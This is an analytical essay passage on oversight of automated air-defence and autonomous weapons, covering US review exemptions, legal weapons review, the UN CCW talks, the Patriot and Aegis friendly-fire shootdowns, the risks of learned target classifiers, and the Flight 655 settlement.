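The main argument for an exemption from senior review is that a salvo may leave an operator no time to approve each shot. A weapon that destroys incoming missiles also protects the people behind it. The exemption waives only the senior review, so exempt weapons still need realistic tests and a legal review, and an operator must be able to stop them.

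But the exemption depends on the attack a weapon is supposed to counter, not on the other air traffic nearby, which determines the danger to friendly and civil aircraft. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine missiles over several weeks and spent the rest of the time among friendly aircraft. The restriction to "materiel targets" also protects people less than it seems to, because a fighter or an airliner presumably counts as materiel even with people on board.

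Ending the exemption might not have saved anyone in 2003, because Patriot had entered service about two decades earlier, when reviewers would have considered a war against the Soviet Union. However, the 2023 directive calls for a new senior review if an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or intended operating environment change substantially. Exempt weapons appear to escape that review too, which is a good reason to narrow the exemption. The Pentagon could keep the exemption for automatic fire during a heavy raid but require a senior review before crews use automatic mode in crowded airspace.

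According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 bars the services from repeating a weapon's safety review if its configuration and "use case" are the same, unless a "material change" has made it riskier. Officials must also reuse earlier test results to speed up approvals for commanders who face the same threat, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports.

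Reusing results saves time and makes sense where conditions are alike. But the same drones might threaten both a remote desert base and a base near a busy airport, where the risk of hitting a harmless aircraft would be far higher. The policy will be safe only if officials treat the base near the airport as a different use case or a material change.

### Legal review and a weapon's expected use

A weapon that is exempt from senior review must still be lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its armed forces review weapons under their own rules.

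Lawyers cannot review a weapon without knowing how the force expects to use it. One rule they apply forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. Whether a missile crew can direct their fire at bombers and not airliners depends on the sensors, the traffic and the time they have. The review therefore considers the weapon's normal expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse. A finding that a ship's missiles are lawful in the open ocean would offer little assurance that they are also lawful in a gunfight beneath an airline route.

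A legal review would probably have missed that Patriot's software could mistake friendly jets for missiles, even if the lawyers had known how crowded the sky would be. The law of armed conflict protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, but it does not protect a force's own pilots from their comrades' mistakes. Software with this fault could therefore pass the review, unless a reviewer realised that it might also mistake airliners for missiles.

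The short deadline for legal review adds to the difficulty. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should complete counter-drone reviews within ten days of receiving the required information. That may be enough time for a familiar weapon if the information includes the places and traffic in which crews will use it. If it includes only the weapon's specifications, extra time would not make up for what is missing.

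### The UN talks and the Red Cross

States have also been discussing international limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. In 2023 the treaty's expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage, and how long, where and on what scale it operates. These limits are elements of an operating envelope, but the group's conclusions were not binding.

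The rules were still not binding after the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. The treaty has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

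The instrument may also contain weaker safeguards than earlier drafts. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, relaying a Washington Post report, says that in September American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement for autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, along with a provision for a person to check certain targets that AI had identified. The reported deletions do not include the limits on targets, time, place and scale, so those may remain.

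For Patriot, the loss of the word "reliable" could matter more than the loss of a human check. The crew that shot down the Tornado did check the target, but their IFF query could not identify a friendly aircraft whose transponder was dead. The American position is also odd given the June memorandum, which requires the government's own AI to be reliable. American diplomats may accept that standard at home but not want other governments to judge whether the United States meets it.

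The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For the rest, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, allow use only in situations such as those where no civilians are present, and require effective human supervision. According to Anews, the ICRC regretted the "missed" opportunity after the Review Conference and urged governments to act on a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument.

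The ICRC's rules only partly address the shootdowns. They restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians, and the presence of civilians was the problem in the airspace near Bandar Abbas. But this restriction would not have applied to the Vincennes, because its crew fired manually, and it would not have protected the Tornado's crew, who were not civilians. The requirement for supervision that allows timely intervention is the most relevant rule for the F/A-18, which an automatic launch probably destroyed.

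Restricting defensive weapons in this way also has a drawback. Civil aircraft may be overhead at any time in the Strait of Hormuz, so a strict rule would forbid a ship there from firing automatically, even against a salvo of missiles aimed at it. A better rule for defence might require the crew either to keep civil aircraft out of the automatic system's range or to show, with measured results, that the system rarely mistakes them for threats.

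### Whether air defence is a precedent

Much of the scholarly argument about autonomous weapons is about whether older air defences are a useful guide to them. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that they are, because air defence has made a smaller human role normal. As states automated more of the work, operators more often supervised systems they did not fully understand, with little time to question them. Bode and Watts argue that governments came to accept this without openly deciding how much human control was enough.

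Patriot supports their argument well, because the requirement for "positive human control" demanded little in practice. The Vincennes is a weaker example, because people identified the airliner, repeated the false altitude and turned the firing key. Accidents are also a selective sample that does not show how often supervisors stopped a bad shot, as Alpha Battery's officers reportedly did. But the claim about what governments accept does not depend on accident rates. In its April doctrine, the Pentagon foresees a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV. Patriot's automatic mode has worked in much that way for decades. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

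Paul Scharre considers a different danger in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the amount of damage a failing weapon could do before a person regains control. A soldier who misidentifies an aircraft may make one mistake, but an automatic system can repeat its mistake as long as it has targets and ammunition, and every unit with the same software may share the fault. When fifteen false missiles reportedly appeared on Echo Battery's screen, the officers held fire. If the launchers had been ready and the system had been in automatic mode, it might have fired at several of them before anyone intervened.

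In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre also draws a more hopeful lesson from Aegis. He contrasts the Army's trust in Patriot with the way Aegis crews plan and adjust their automation, and he credits the Navy's training and discipline with making a complex weapon safer. The friendly-fire incident involving USS Gettysburg weakens that contrast, but one event is not enough to overturn it.

Some governments deny that such systems are autonomous weapons. In 2016 France told the CCW talks that supervised weapons and existing automatic systems should not count as autonomous weapons, because the term implied a complete absence of human supervision. In 2018 China proposed a definition that neither Patriot nor Aegis would meet, because it included the ability to learn from the environment and develop beyond what people expected.

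These definitions determine which weapons a treaty would cover. A government may have good reasons not to restrict its existing defences further, but the definitions do not show that experience with those defences is irrelevant. Hawley has encountered a similar claim among supporters of newer automation, who seem to think that better technology makes the old problems obsolete. He answers that many of the problems lie with people and organisations, and that the technology "may be the easiest of all to address". A machine-learning system would still need operators who know when to doubt it, and the Army struggled to train such operators even for software whose rules engineers had written.

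### Programmed criteria and learned classifiers

The analogy is harder to judge for classification, because engineers wrote Patriot's criteria, whereas a learned classifier's criteria come from labelled examples, such as recordings of missiles and aircraft.

A learned classifier can still acquire Patriot's bad rule about missing IFF replies. If every friendly aircraft in its training recordings has a working transponder, the classifier may learn to treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, even though nobody chose that rule. A Tornado with a failed transponder would then be in danger again.

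It can also mislead a crew after seeing plenty of good examples, if the mix of traffic is different. Suppose that developers train a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, and that its probabilities are accurate for that mix. It gives a new track a 99 per cent chance of being a missile. Starting from even odds, the evidence therefore favours a missile by 99 to 1. In Iraq the starting odds were about 1 to 4,600, so the correct odds would be

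99 × 1/4,600 ≈ 1/46

which is a chance of about 2 per cent. Developers can correct the figure if they know the traffic in advance. A crew who see only "99 per cent" have no reason to suspect that it needs correcting.

The most important difference is that such faults are harder to find and repair in learned classifiers. The RAF Board could point to Patriot's written criteria and recommend narrower ones. Many learned classifiers have millions of numerical settings, and no single setting determines how steeply an aircraft may descend before it is classified as a missile. Developers can retrain the classifier with more examples, but this may cause new errors on tracks it previously got right. The directive's requirement to retest after changes is therefore even more important for learned systems.

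A learned classifier is also harder to test than written criteria. Testers who know the written criteria can calculate which descents meet them and fly those descents. They can search for tracks that fool a learned classifier, but they cannot be sure they have found them all, and an enemy can search too.

A learned system's training recordings, however, are direct evidence of what its developers assumed, which investigators of Aegis and Patriot mostly had to infer. An examiner could count how many recordings show a friendly aircraft descending towards the radar without an IFF reply. If there were none, the examiner would have found an obvious gap before the system reached a battery. A learned classifier might also outperform written rules by picking up small differences between the radar echoes of a jet and a missile.

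The Patriot shootdowns are a reasonable precedent for how a classifier can fail outside its assumed conditions, but a poor guide to how often a learned classifier would fail. On the Vincennes, Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft and its altitude data were correct, so the incident is not a precedent for classifier failure. It is relevant to learned systems mainly as a warning about relying on the crew as a safeguard.

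### The settlement over Flight 655

Courts have given little guidance on whether a state is responsible for using a weapon in unsuitable conditions. In its case over Flight 655 at the International Court of Justice, Iran relied on the Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs civil aviation, and the Montreal Convention of 1971, which concerns attacks on civil aircraft. The United States objected in 1991 that the court had no jurisdiction. The court never ruled on this objection, because the two governments settled on 9 February 1996 and the case was removed from the court's list that month.

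The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died, as part of a $131.8 million settlement. Families were to receive $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. The United States expressed deep regret but did not admit legal liability.

Some relatives had already sued in the American courts. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims against the government and companies that had helped to build Aegis. The judges held that American law imposed no duty of reasonable care towards people whom forces fired on in combat, even if the forces had mistaken a civilian aircraft for a military one. They therefore did not have to decide whether Aegis was defectively designed.

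Had the case not been settled, the International Court of Justice might have considered whether an honest mistake could excuse the shootdown, and whether the United States was at fault for placing a warship where its crew had so little time to recognise an airliner. In 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, governments adopted an amendment to the Chicago Convention against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. The amendment came into force only in 1998, and it preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence. The settlement left undecided whether a state can claim self-defence when its crew fires at an airliner by mistake.
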